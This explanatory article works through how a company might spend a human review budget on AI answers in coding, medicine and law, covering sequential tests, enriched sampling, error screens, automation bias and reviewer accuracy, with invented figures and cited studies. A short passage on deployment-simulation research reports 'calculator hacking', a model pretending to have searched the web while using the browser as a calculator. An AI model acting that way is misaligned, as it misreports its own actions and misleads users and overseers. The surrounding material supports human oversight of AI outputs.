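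When a few severe events are almost certain, a comparison is more useful than checking that none occur. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* reports a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 such problems in that population anyway, so they added a control group of similar size. The invented company could likewise compare the new model with the old one, or with human professionals.

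### Stopping early

Under a plan that allows no severe errors, reviewers can stop at the first one because the system has already failed. If the true severe-error rate in law is 3%, they will find one after about 33 reviews on average, so the company spends about $2,700 instead of $23,920. The savings leave just enough money for the 947-review plan in medicine, which allows one severe error. The company should test law first and choose the medical plan once it knows the legal result. Because the lawyers can't review medical answers, this works only if the company pays by the review and can find enough doctors.

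Stopping early to pass a system is harder. If the company checks the results every day and releases as soon as they look good, it gives luck many chances. A sequential test allows for these repeated checks. The standard one, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well two possible error rates explain the results. For medicine, the company could compare 0.1% with the limit of 0.5%:

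- The score starts at 1.
- Each acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.999 ÷ 0.995, or about 1.004.
- Each severe error multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.005, or one fifth.
- The system passes if the score reaches 20.

A system at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of its score ever reaching 20, however often the company checks. With no severe errors, the system passes after 747 reviews, compared with 598 in the fixed plan, but a single severe error no longer ends the test. Each one adds about 400 reviews instead. The company can also stop whenever the score looks hopeless, since ending the test without a release can't result in an unsafe system being released.

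In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use a related method to assess how likely the next output is to contain a type of failure that hasn't yet appeared. They focus on new types because developers can often fix a failure once they have seen it. In their method, an imaginary gambler bets that the probability of a new type is below a chosen threshold. The gambler gains money with each output that contains no new type of failure and loses money with each output that contains one. Testing can stop once the gambler has enough money.

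Early in testing, almost every failure is new, so a gambler who bet everything from the start would lose heavily. The method therefore spreads the money over bets that begin at different times. This works because the chance of a new type can only fall as testers discover more types, so an upper bound on that chance from earlier outputs also holds for later ones.

Li and colleagues tried this on real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. To show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of a new type of failure, they needed 3,045 correctly labelled sessions on average. At the invented company's coding price, that would cost about $122,000. This test doesn't measure how often known failures recur, so a system that keeps making the same severe error could pass. The company would still need to test the overall severe-error rate.

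### Oversampling risky answers

In enriched sampling, reviewers read more of the risky-looking answers than they would in a random sample, and each result is then weighted to correct for this. It is similar to stratified sampling, but the chance of selection can differ for every answer.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses enriched sampling to measure what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for over a year. Safety models first give each item a risk score. The system then draws items at random with a probability proportional to:

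Sampling weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection. A language model labels the sampled items, and people check a random subset of its labels. The system then divides each item's views by its chance of selection:

Violating share of views = sum of (views ÷ chance of selection) for violating items ÷ the same sum for all sampled items

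An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. The risk score affects which items the system reads, but it doesn't determine whether they break a rule.

For the same number of labels, adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11.4 times in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the precision of its estimates. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues with invented data, the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When they made the score less accurate, the estimate stayed right on average but the interval widened by up to 63%.

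Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The sample then contained very few safe-looking items, and each one counted for a huge number of others.

For the invented company, suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 medical answers concern risky matters such as drug doses. They contain 16 severe errors, and the other 8,000 answers contain 4, so the overall rate is 0.2%. A random sample of 600 would find 1.2 severe errors on average, while 300 reviews from each group would find about 2.6. Dividing 2.6 by 600 gives 0.43%, more than twice the true rate. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the traffic:

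0.2 × 0.8% + 0.8 × 0.05% = 0.2%

This estimate is about as precise as one from 940 random reviews. But with 540 risky answers and only 60 others, its variance would be 78% higher than with a random sample, because one severe error among the 60 would be weighted to represent 133 answers. Li and colleagues, whose method can also use enriched samples, require a cap on these weights. A company can cap them by drawing a fixed share of its reviews from ordinary traffic. If that share is a quarter, no answer can count more than four times as much as it would in a random sample.

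Enrichment is less helpful for showing that a system is safe. If all 600 reviews in the even split are clean, the 300 ordinary answers are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1% in their group, or 0.8% of all traffic. A clean random sample of 600 gives an upper bound of 0.5%. The enriched sample gives a smaller upper bound only if the company already has good evidence that severe errors are much more common among the answers it calls risky. Enrichment is better for rejecting a bad system quickly and for testing risky answers against a separate limit.

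### Hand-picked hard cases

Many safety tests use questions that experts chose because models tend to fail them. These tests find failures efficiently and show developers what to fix, but they cannot be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary use. With enriched sampling, evaluators can estimate that rate because they record each answer's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Hand-picked questions have no known chance of selection, so their results cannot be weighted this way.

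*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's rate of unsafe answers on difficult test prompts can be very different from its rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of those about violence, but in ordinary use the rate for violence was 13.7 per 100,000 answers. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in ordinary use. The rates moved in the same direction in 16 of 27 such comparisons.

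Estimating a rate requires representative questions, which are hard to get for a model that has no users yet. Williams and colleagues take past conversations with an older model, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. This method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half, it was right in 12, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

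The predicted rates are less reliable. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, they were on average no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, which more reviews wouldn't fix. A company that approves a system based on replayed conversations should therefore release it gradually and repeat the test on live answers.

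Hard cases are also still needed to test for disasters too rare to appear in a random sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a million simulated ones. The hypothetical company should test its medical system on known dangerous questions, such as those about overdoses, and withhold the system if the answers are unacceptable. It would still need all 598 random reviews even if the system scored well on those questions.

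### When another review is worth buying

A review has value for a release decision only if its result could change that decision. The value of information is how much better the company expects to do by deciding after the reviews instead of before them. The reviews are worth doing if this value exceeds their cost.

Suppose the medical system's true severe-error rate is either 0.2% or 1%, and the company thinks there is an 80% chance that it is 0.2%. Releasing the system would bring a net benefit of $500,000 at the lower rate and a net loss of $1 million at the higher rate, including the harm to patients. Withholding it would bring no gain or loss. The company could follow any of these policies.

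| Policy (invented) | Expected benefit before review costs |
|---|---|
| Release without reviews | $200,000 |
| Release if 598 reviews find no severe errors | $120,000 |
| Release if 598 reviews find at most three | $356,000 |
| Release only if the true rate is 0.2%, with perfect knowledge | $400,000 |

If the company allows at most three severe errors, the reviews add $156,000 and cost $59,800. If it allows none, the same reviews leave it worse off than having no reviews, because it withholds a good system 70% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly warns that cautious 95% bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends using all available information about the risk, including what was known before the test.

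The decision can depend too heavily on the company's prior belief, and a company eager to release can persuade itself that its system is probably safe. At a prior of 95%, even perfect knowledge would add only $50,000, so the company could justify skipping the 598 reviews, although a shorter test might still be worthwhile. The policy that allows three severe errors would also pass a system exactly at the 0.5% limit about 65% of the time. When a regulator or hospital has set the limit, the company should use a test with a fixed 5% risk of wrongly passing a system. The value of information is more useful for decisions the company may make by its own standards, and for dividing reviewers among domains.

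The company should assign the next review to a domain where a plausible result would change what it does, and where the consequences of a wrong decision would be serious enough to justify the review. If the system has already failed in law, more legal reviews won't change the decision until developers improve it. If the company would release the system for coding whatever the reviewers found, its 59 coding reviews won't affect that decision either, though they may still help to measure harm.

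## Catching wrong answers before users see them

Reviewing an answer before the user sees it protects them only if the answer is wrong and the reviewer notices and corrects it or holds it back. The best split of the review budget for this purpose can therefore differ greatly from the best splits for measurement and release decisions.

### Harm prevented per dollar

If reviewers read random answers and stop every error they come across, then:

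Harm prevented per dollar = error rate × harm weight ÷ price per review

For the invented company, this gives 0.2 × 1 ÷ 40 = 0.005 units of harm prevented per dollar in coding, 0.04 × 50 ÷ 100 = 0.02 in medicine and 0.1 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.0125 in law. The whole $100,000 should go to medicine, where it buys 1,000 reviews. About 40 of the reviewed answers will be wrong, and stopping them all prevents 2,000 units of harm.

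Law gets no money, even though it has more expected harm than medicine, because the formula doesn't include volume. A domain's volume only limits how many reviews the company can usefully buy there. The thousandth random medical review is as likely to find an error as the first, so the company has no reason to move money elsewhere until reviewers have read all 10,000 medical answers, which would cost $1 million. When the goal is measurement, the first reviews in a domain are the most informative, so it is better to spread reviews across domains. Using the cost-aware Neyman split to catch errors would prevent about 1,570 units of harm, and splitting the money by traffic would prevent 875.

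A small change in medicine's harm weight can move the whole budget between law and medicine. The budget would all go to law if the weight were 31 instead of 50, and to medicine if it were 32. Near that point a dollar prevents almost the same harm in either domain, so choosing the wrong one prevents only slightly less harm.

The bigger problem is that 2,000 units is only 3% of the monthly total of 62,000. Most random reviews find nothing wrong.

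### Adding a screen

Suppose the company builds a screen for law, a program that picks out suspicious legal answers. It flags 3,000 answers, or 10% of all legal answers, and these contain 1,500 errors, or half of all legal errors. Half of the flagged answers are therefore wrong, compared with 10% of all legal answers. Reviewing a flagged answer can prevent 0.5 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.0625 units of harm per dollar, three times as much as reviewing a random medical answer. The same $100,000 buys 1,250 reviews of flagged legal answers, which stop up to 625 errors and prevent up to 6,250 units of harm.

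Law now gets the whole budget instead of none of it because the company has become better at finding bad law answers, even though law answers are no worse than before. With the screen in place, the company should buy reviews in the order of this table, moving down a row only when it has read everything in the row above.

| Group of answers (invented) | Number | Harm prevented per dollar | Cost of reading all |
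|---|---|---|---|
| Law, flagged | 3,000 | 0.0625 | $240,000 |
| Medicine | 10,000 | 0.02 | $1,000,000 |
| Law, not flagged | 27,000 | 0.0069 | $2,160,000 |
| Coding | 60,000 | 0.005 | $2,400,000 |

Even a weak screen could change the split. If the 10% of legal answers that it flags contained just over 16% of the legal errors, reviewing them would be a better use of money than reviewing random medical answers. No coding screen could match the legal one, because even if every flagged coding answer were wrong, a review would prevent only 1 unit for $40, or 0.025 per dollar. A medical screen would be the most valuable. If it also flagged 10% of answers, and these contained half the errors, the budget would exactly cover the 1,000 flagged answers and prevent up to 10,000 units. A company should therefore compare the cost of building a screen with the cost of hiring more reviewers.

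This policy lets every medical error through to users, unless the company first sets money aside to protect patients. Reserving $20,000 for random medical reviews would reduce the total harm prevented by about 850 units. Some money should also go to random checks of unflagged legal answers, because the company can't otherwise tell whether the screen still catches half of the errors.

How much a screen helps depends on the model and the signal. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which financial answers people should review. One was a probe, a small program that predicts errors from a model's internal activity. When reviewers could read 20% of answers, ranking by the probe caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors made by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, than ranking by the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. The gain was 12 points for Gemma-2-9B.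 For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe only matched a ranking based on the model's outputs, which were already informative.

Two similarly accurate systems can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second system's errors were easier to pick out.

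### The review-value rule

Instead of sorting answers into flagged and unflagged groups, a company can score each answer and put the highest scores at the front of the queue. Park and colleagues propose this score:

Review value = risk × ease of correction × impact ÷ cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, and impact corresponds to the harm weight. Ease of correction is the product of two ratings and ranges from 0 to 1. The first rates whether the available evidence shows what needs changing, and the second rates whether there is one clear way to change it. A wrong number copied from a table gets high ratings on both. A claim that extends a finding to people it doesn't apply to gets low ratings, because a reviewer may see that it goes too far without knowing what it should say. If ease of correction is 1 for every answer, the score equals harm prevented per dollar.

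Suppose a medical answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and a legal answer a 50% chance, with the usual weights and prices. If we ignore how easily a reviewer can correct each error, the medical answer comes first, at 0.1 units per dollar compared with 0.0625 for the legal one. If a reviewer could fix the legal error 90% of the time and the medical one only 30% of the time, the legal answer would come first, at about 0.056 compared with 0.03.

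If a queue mixes domains, its risk scores have to be accurate probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that when reviewers read a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, only the order of the scores matters. That holds for a queue of medical answers with equal weights and costs. But suppose the screen squared the probabilities for the two answers above, reporting 4% instead of 20% for the medical answer and 25% instead of 50% for the legal one. The order within each domain would stay the same, but the medical answer's value, before any allowance for ease of correction, would fall to 0.02 and the legal answer's to 0.031, so the legal answer would wrongly move ahead. Before merging the queues, the company should check in each domain separately that about 20% of the answers with a score of 20% are wrong.

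Estimates of review time should include correcting an answer as well as reading it. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that clinicians in a simulation took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), adapting a model to individual doctors' writing styles reduced editing by 26%. If editing took up most of the review time, a saving of that size would let reviewers check up to a third more answers in the same number of hours.

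### Why unequal costs make exact selection hard

Taking answers from the top of the queue until the money runs out gives the best possible selection when every review costs the same, but it may not when costs differ. Suppose $200 is left. Reviewing a medical answer costs $120 and would prevent 30 units of harm on average, or 0.25 per dollar. Reviewing either of two legal answers costs $100 and would prevent 20 units on average, or 0.2 per dollar. The medical answer comes first in the queue, and reviewing it leaves $80, which is too little for either legal answer. Skipping it and reviewing both legal answers would prevent 40 units instead of 30.

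Computer scientists call this the 0-1 knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a limit, and each item is either included or left out. Every additional answer doubles the number of possible sets, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. Park and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by value per dollar is a shortcut.

The shortcut is good enough for most companies. It loses less than the value of the first review that no longer fits the budget, and the hypothetical company buys about 1,000 reviews a month. This loss matters more for a single reviewer with one free day and a pile of contracts that take one to five hours each. That reviewer can try a few combinations by hand or use standard software.

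### A test of the rule

Park and colleagues compared their rule with a queue based on risk alone. They built 720 answers from two public datasets, one of questions about financial reports and one of scientific claims. Half of the answers were correct, and the rest contained errors that the researchers had added on purpose, such as a changed number or a reversed direction. Both queues used the same risk score, but the review-value queue also used estimates of impact and ease of correction. All reviews had the same cost, so the main test didn't examine the knapsack problem.

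The figures below show the results when reviewers could check 20% of the answers, or 144. Each is an average over 32 runs, and lower is better.

| Measure | Risk alone | Review value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Share of errors left uncorrected | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by severity | 0.549 | 0.668 |

The first measure could hardly have shown a difference between the two queues. With 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, at least 60% of the errors had to go unreviewed. Both queues were at or near that limit because almost every answer they selected was wrong. Choosing answers at random left 80% unreviewed.

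The second measure counts an error as corrected only if a reviewer would have seen it and a fixed rule could repair it from the source. By this measure, the review-value queue corrected about 102 errors, compared with 43.

It did worse on the third measure, the severity-weighted share of errors left unreviewed, which rose by 0.119 because the easiest errors to correct were also the least severe. The next table shows the values the researchers assigned to each type of error and the share of each type that the review-value queue left unreviewed in one run.

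| Type of error | Ease of correction | Impact | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

For the same risk, a changed number scores 1.00 and a wrong conclusion only 0.60, although the wrong conclusion is three times as serious. Reviewers would have read nearly all the changed numbers and none of the overstated claims.

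The better queue therefore depends on whether reviewers can hold answers back or only correct them. If they can only correct answers, sending them errors they can't fix achieves little. If they can also hold answers back, they can stop an error without knowing the right answer. In that case, the risk-only queue would have stopped 45% of the severity-weighted errors and the review-value queue 33%. Park and colleagues give no credit for holding an answer back, but a company that reviews answers before release can nearly always hold one back. It should therefore define ease of correction as the share of harm that a review removes by any means. Holding an answer back can also cause harm, as NOHARM's result for a doctor who does nothing suggests.

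Severity-weighted exposure doesn't always increase. In a smaller trial with 200 answers, a language model supplied the risk scores, and the full rule lowered the severity-weighted share from 0.688 to 0.643. Dropping impact from the rule while keeping ease of correction raised that share to 0.774, but it reduced the share of uncorrected errors more than the full rule did.

The main result also depends on values the researchers chose by hand. When they raised both ratings behind ease of correction by 0.2, the review-value queue lost its advantage, leaving 0.888 of the errors uncorrected compared with 0.881 for risk alone. When they changed the ratings at random by up to 0.3, it still did better than risk alone in 84.3% of trials. It also did better when only 5% of the answers were wrong, leaving 0.551 of the errors uncorrected compared with 0.632.

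No human reviewed any answers in the main test, and the researchers constructed the errors, the repair rules and the weights. The results show that the choice of score can change which errors get through, but a hospital or a law firm can't use them to estimate how much harm it would avoid. A company that wants to use the rule should replace the hand-set values with its own records of how often reviewers fixed or stopped each kind of error.

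### How often people miss a model's errors

Reviewers often miss errors in the answers they read, and the figures for the invented company so far don't account for this. One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how people may follow incorrect advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Both can happen in a review queue, and the second is a particular danger for answers that a screen has passed.

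PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the most relevant medical evidence, a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, which they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of these on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. If the invented company's medical reviewers missed the same share, its 1,000 random reviews would prevent about 670 units of harm instead of 2,000. Random checks would then prevent more harm in law than in medicine if lawyers caught more than about 53% of the errors they read.

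Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. A person whose only task is to look for errors might be more suspicious than these doctors, who were making diagnoses.

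Experience somewhat protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. For inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. According to the review, nobody has directly tested whether the fluent text of language models strengthens this tendency to accept AI suggestions.

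Coding reviewers miss errors too, at least when the code passes its tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent, a model that edits and runs code by itself. In some tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the basic checks. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but each of these groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

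The reviewers' confidence was almost useless as a warning. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Still, a company that pays a flat price per review rewards people for rushing. If spending twice as long on each answer more than doubles the share of errors caught, slower reviews prevent more harm per dollar, even though reviewers read half as many answers.

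Human review can work much better than this. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Whoever dictated a note knows what it should say, which may explain part of the difference. Omissions are also particularly hard to spot, according to the same paper. They made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, so the two-thirds miss rate may be closer to what a medical service should expect.

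Warnings about specific answers seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, but the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A company that screens answers could show reviewers the screen's score in the same way, but a green light on a wrong answer might make them less careful.

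Reviewers can also decide what the answer should contain before they read the model's version. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and it seems well suited to catching omissions. It takes longer, so it makes most sense for answers with a high harm weight.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. Most of the evidence concerns images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for written answers. But the invented company's medical reviewers would see one error in 25 answers and one severe error in about 280, and the effect should be strongest when errors are this rare.

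*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. They missed a smaller share when these cells were more common. The students were novices, but professional training may not prevent the effect. A 2013 study of newly trained airport screeners, cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), is subtitled "Trained observers miss rare targets, too".

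Adding more reviewers and taking a majority vote can make matters worse. If each reviewer independently notices an error with probability p, the chance that at least two out of three notice it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If reviewers make mistakes independently, a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer whenever each reviewer has less than a one-half chance of noticing an error. In the student experiment, a majority vote of seven people missed more cells than a single person did. If doctors notice a third of errors, as in the simulation with patient messages, a majority of three would notice only 26%, at three times the price. Acting on any one reviewer's objection would catch 70%, but it would also stop more correct answers. A company that pays for several reviewers per answer should therefore investigate every objection instead of letting the majority overrule it.

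Changing what reviewers see can reduce the effect. In a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app, Epping and colleagues kept the share of unlabelled images showing cancerous cells at 20%. They mixed in images with known answers and told users whether they had labelled those correctly. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

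Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. With feedback images at 20%, groups of nine users who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When users gave probabilities, these tended to be too low, so the researchers corrected them, first for each user and then for the group. The groups then missed about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Correcting only the individual users' probabilities raised individual misses to about 60%, so a company should test any such correction before relying on it.

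The prevalence effect gives screens a second advantage. In the invented company's flagged legal queue, half the answers are wrong, so reviewers have good reason to stay alert and should miss a smaller share of errors than they would in random legal answers. For the same reason, a miss rate from one queue shouldn't be applied to another with a very different error rate.

Reviewers probably miss more wrong answers during long sessions. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people detected fewer rare signals the longer they kept watch. The studies of model outputs described here provide little evidence about this effect, since doctors and programmers handled only 6 to 18 items each, far fewer than a full-time reviewer would read in a week.

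Seeing a recent error may restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps only briefly. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are small, and the fix rate did not differ overall between defects before and after a visible failure. Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work, though practice may explain some of the gain.

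A company could apply these findings by planting answers with known errors in the queue and promptly telling reviewers which ones they missed. Each planted answer uses up a review that could have prevented real harm. If one answer in five is planted, reviewers read 20% fewer real answers, so they must catch at least 1.25 times as large a share of the real errors to catch as many as before. Doctors who start by catching a third would need to catch about 42%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or reviewers will get better at finding the wrong kinds of errors.

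## Matching reviewers of different cost and skill to domains

The best choice of reviewer depends on what reviewers charge, how often they are right and what the reviews are for. A cheap reviewer who misses 40% of errors can be a better choice than the most accurate specialist.

### What reviewers charge

The $500 an hour that *Metric Match* cites for an oncologist seems to come from *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), a project at Microsoft and Stanford. In that project, 13 oncologists read the records of 121 lung cancer patients to trace the right path through the US treatment guidelines for each one. A record took 46.5 minutes on average, or about $390 at that rate. The project used more than 130 hours of specialists' time in all, so the full cost per patient was probably over $500.

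*Metric Match* uses the same hourly price for another medical dataset but assumes each answer takes five minutes to review, which costs about $42. The price of a review can therefore differ ninefold between two tasks at the same hourly rate. A company should time its reviewers during the pilot before it estimates the cost of a review.

In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) set the prices of a doctor, a senior PhD researcher and a junior one in the ratio 5:2:1, based on typical salaries. Their experts did the work during normal paid hours for no extra money, so nobody tested whether a doctor would answer a question for 50 cents. The ratio is therefore a simulation assumption rather than a market price.

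The same experiment does suggest that price shouldn't be the only criterion. Five biomedical experts answered questions to help train a small model, within a simulated budget of $100. Under one method of choosing questions, the trained model got 9.2% of test questions right with randomly picked experts, 11.4% with the cheapest expert and 12.5% with the best-matched expert. A method that weighed match, price and availability reached 15.2%, but it also chose the questions differently. The gaps are small, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers.

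Prices for lawyers and software engineers are less well documented. The *GDPval* gradings described earlier work out at about $47 an hour, but that is an average over many occupations, and contractors usually charge more than the median wage. The invented company's $80 for a legal review would buy 101 minutes at $47 an hour and less than 10 minutes at $500 an hour. Quotes from the company's own market are a better guide than either rate.

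### How often experts agree

Unell and colleagues gave 11 of their records to two oncologists, who chose the same treatment for 7 of them. With so few records, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 31% to 89%. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two oncologists from a panel of four independently answered each of about 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 for the simplest questions, 0.60 for harder ones and 0.57 for the hardest.

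In law, the two lawyers in Curran and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.66, which is in the same range. Studies of code often avoid the question of reviewer agreement by using software or known defects as the standard. Blain and Noiseux did this, as did Dissanayake and colleagues.

Kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on the reviewers, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking domains. Suppose two specialists each catch 90% of wrong answers and pass 95% of right ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the answers are wrong, the specialists agree on 86% of all answers and their kappa is 0.72. If only 4% are wrong, they agree on 90%, but their kappa drops to 0.36, because two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. A low kappa in medicine may therefore only mean that wrong medical answers are rare. Agreement rates also don't reveal mistakes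 that both reviewers make.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful for allocation. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer marks wrong, and specificity is the share of right answers that the reviewer marks right. Suppose the invented company can hire either of these reviewers for medicine, where 4% of answers are wrong.

| Reviewer (invented) | Price per review | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrong answers marked wrong, per 100 read | Right answers marked wrong, per 100 read |
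|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | $100 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Generalist | $40 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

The specialist marks 8.4% of answers as wrong and the generalist marks 12%. Both wrongly flag more answers than they correctly flag, because there are 24 right answers for every wrong one. A company that used these figures as its error rate would report two or three times the true rate.

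The company can work back to the true rate if it knows how often the reviewer makes each kind of mistake. Let p be the true error rate and q the share of answers marked wrong:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It gives (0.084 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 4% for the specialist and (0.12 − 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 4% for the generalist. The denominator is the share of wrong answers the reviewer marks wrong minus the share of right answers the reviewer marks wrong. If it were zero, the verdicts would contain no information about the error rate.

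In a small sample, the correction can give a negative error rate, which the company should treat as zero. For example, if the specialist happens to mark only 4 of 100 answers wrong, the corrected rate is −1.2%.

A more serious problem is that specificity is hard to know precisely. If the specialist's true specificity is 0.94 and the company assumes 0.95, the corrected error rate will be about 5.1% instead of 4%. The same 0.01 error for the generalist gives 5.9%. Reviewing more ordinary answers doesn't help, because the formula would still use the wrong specificity. To estimate specificity, the company has to test reviewers on answers it already knows are right. If it tests the specialist on 200 of them, chance variation in that test alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

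### Cost per unit of precision

Reviewers' mistakes also make the estimate less precise. Dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 magnifies the effect of chance, so with n reviews:

Variance of the corrected rate = q(1 − q) ÷ (n × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²)

Doubling the money doubles n and halves the variance. The product of cost and variance therefore stays the same at any budget, and the company can use it to compare reviewers. A lower number is better:

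Specialist: $100 × 0.084 × 0.916 ÷ 0.85² = 10.65

Generalist: $40 × 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 0.5² = 16.90

To get a standard error of 2 percentage points, the company would need about 266 specialist reviews, costing $26,600, or 1,056 generalist reviews, costing $42,200. Generalists would have to charge about $25 per review to match the specialists' total cost. This comparison assumes that the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity are known.

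A perfect reviewer at $100 would score 3.84, so even the specialist's modest mistakes nearly triple the cost of measuring medical errors. Reviewers' mistakes matter less in domains where errors are common. The earlier Neyman split assumed perfect reviewers. If reviewers in all three domains were as accurate as this specialist, the best split would change from 196 coding, 506 medical and 520 legal reviews to about 160, 564 and 466. The standard error of total harm would rise by half, from about 6,100 units to 9,200. Reviewers' mistakes therefore affect the precision of the company's estimate more than the best way to divide its budget.

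The ranking of the two reviewers reverses when the goal is to catch errors. With $100,000, the specialist reads 1,000 answers and stops 36 errors, while the generalist reads 2,500 and stops 60. But the generalist also stops 240 correct answers, compared with 48 for the specialist.

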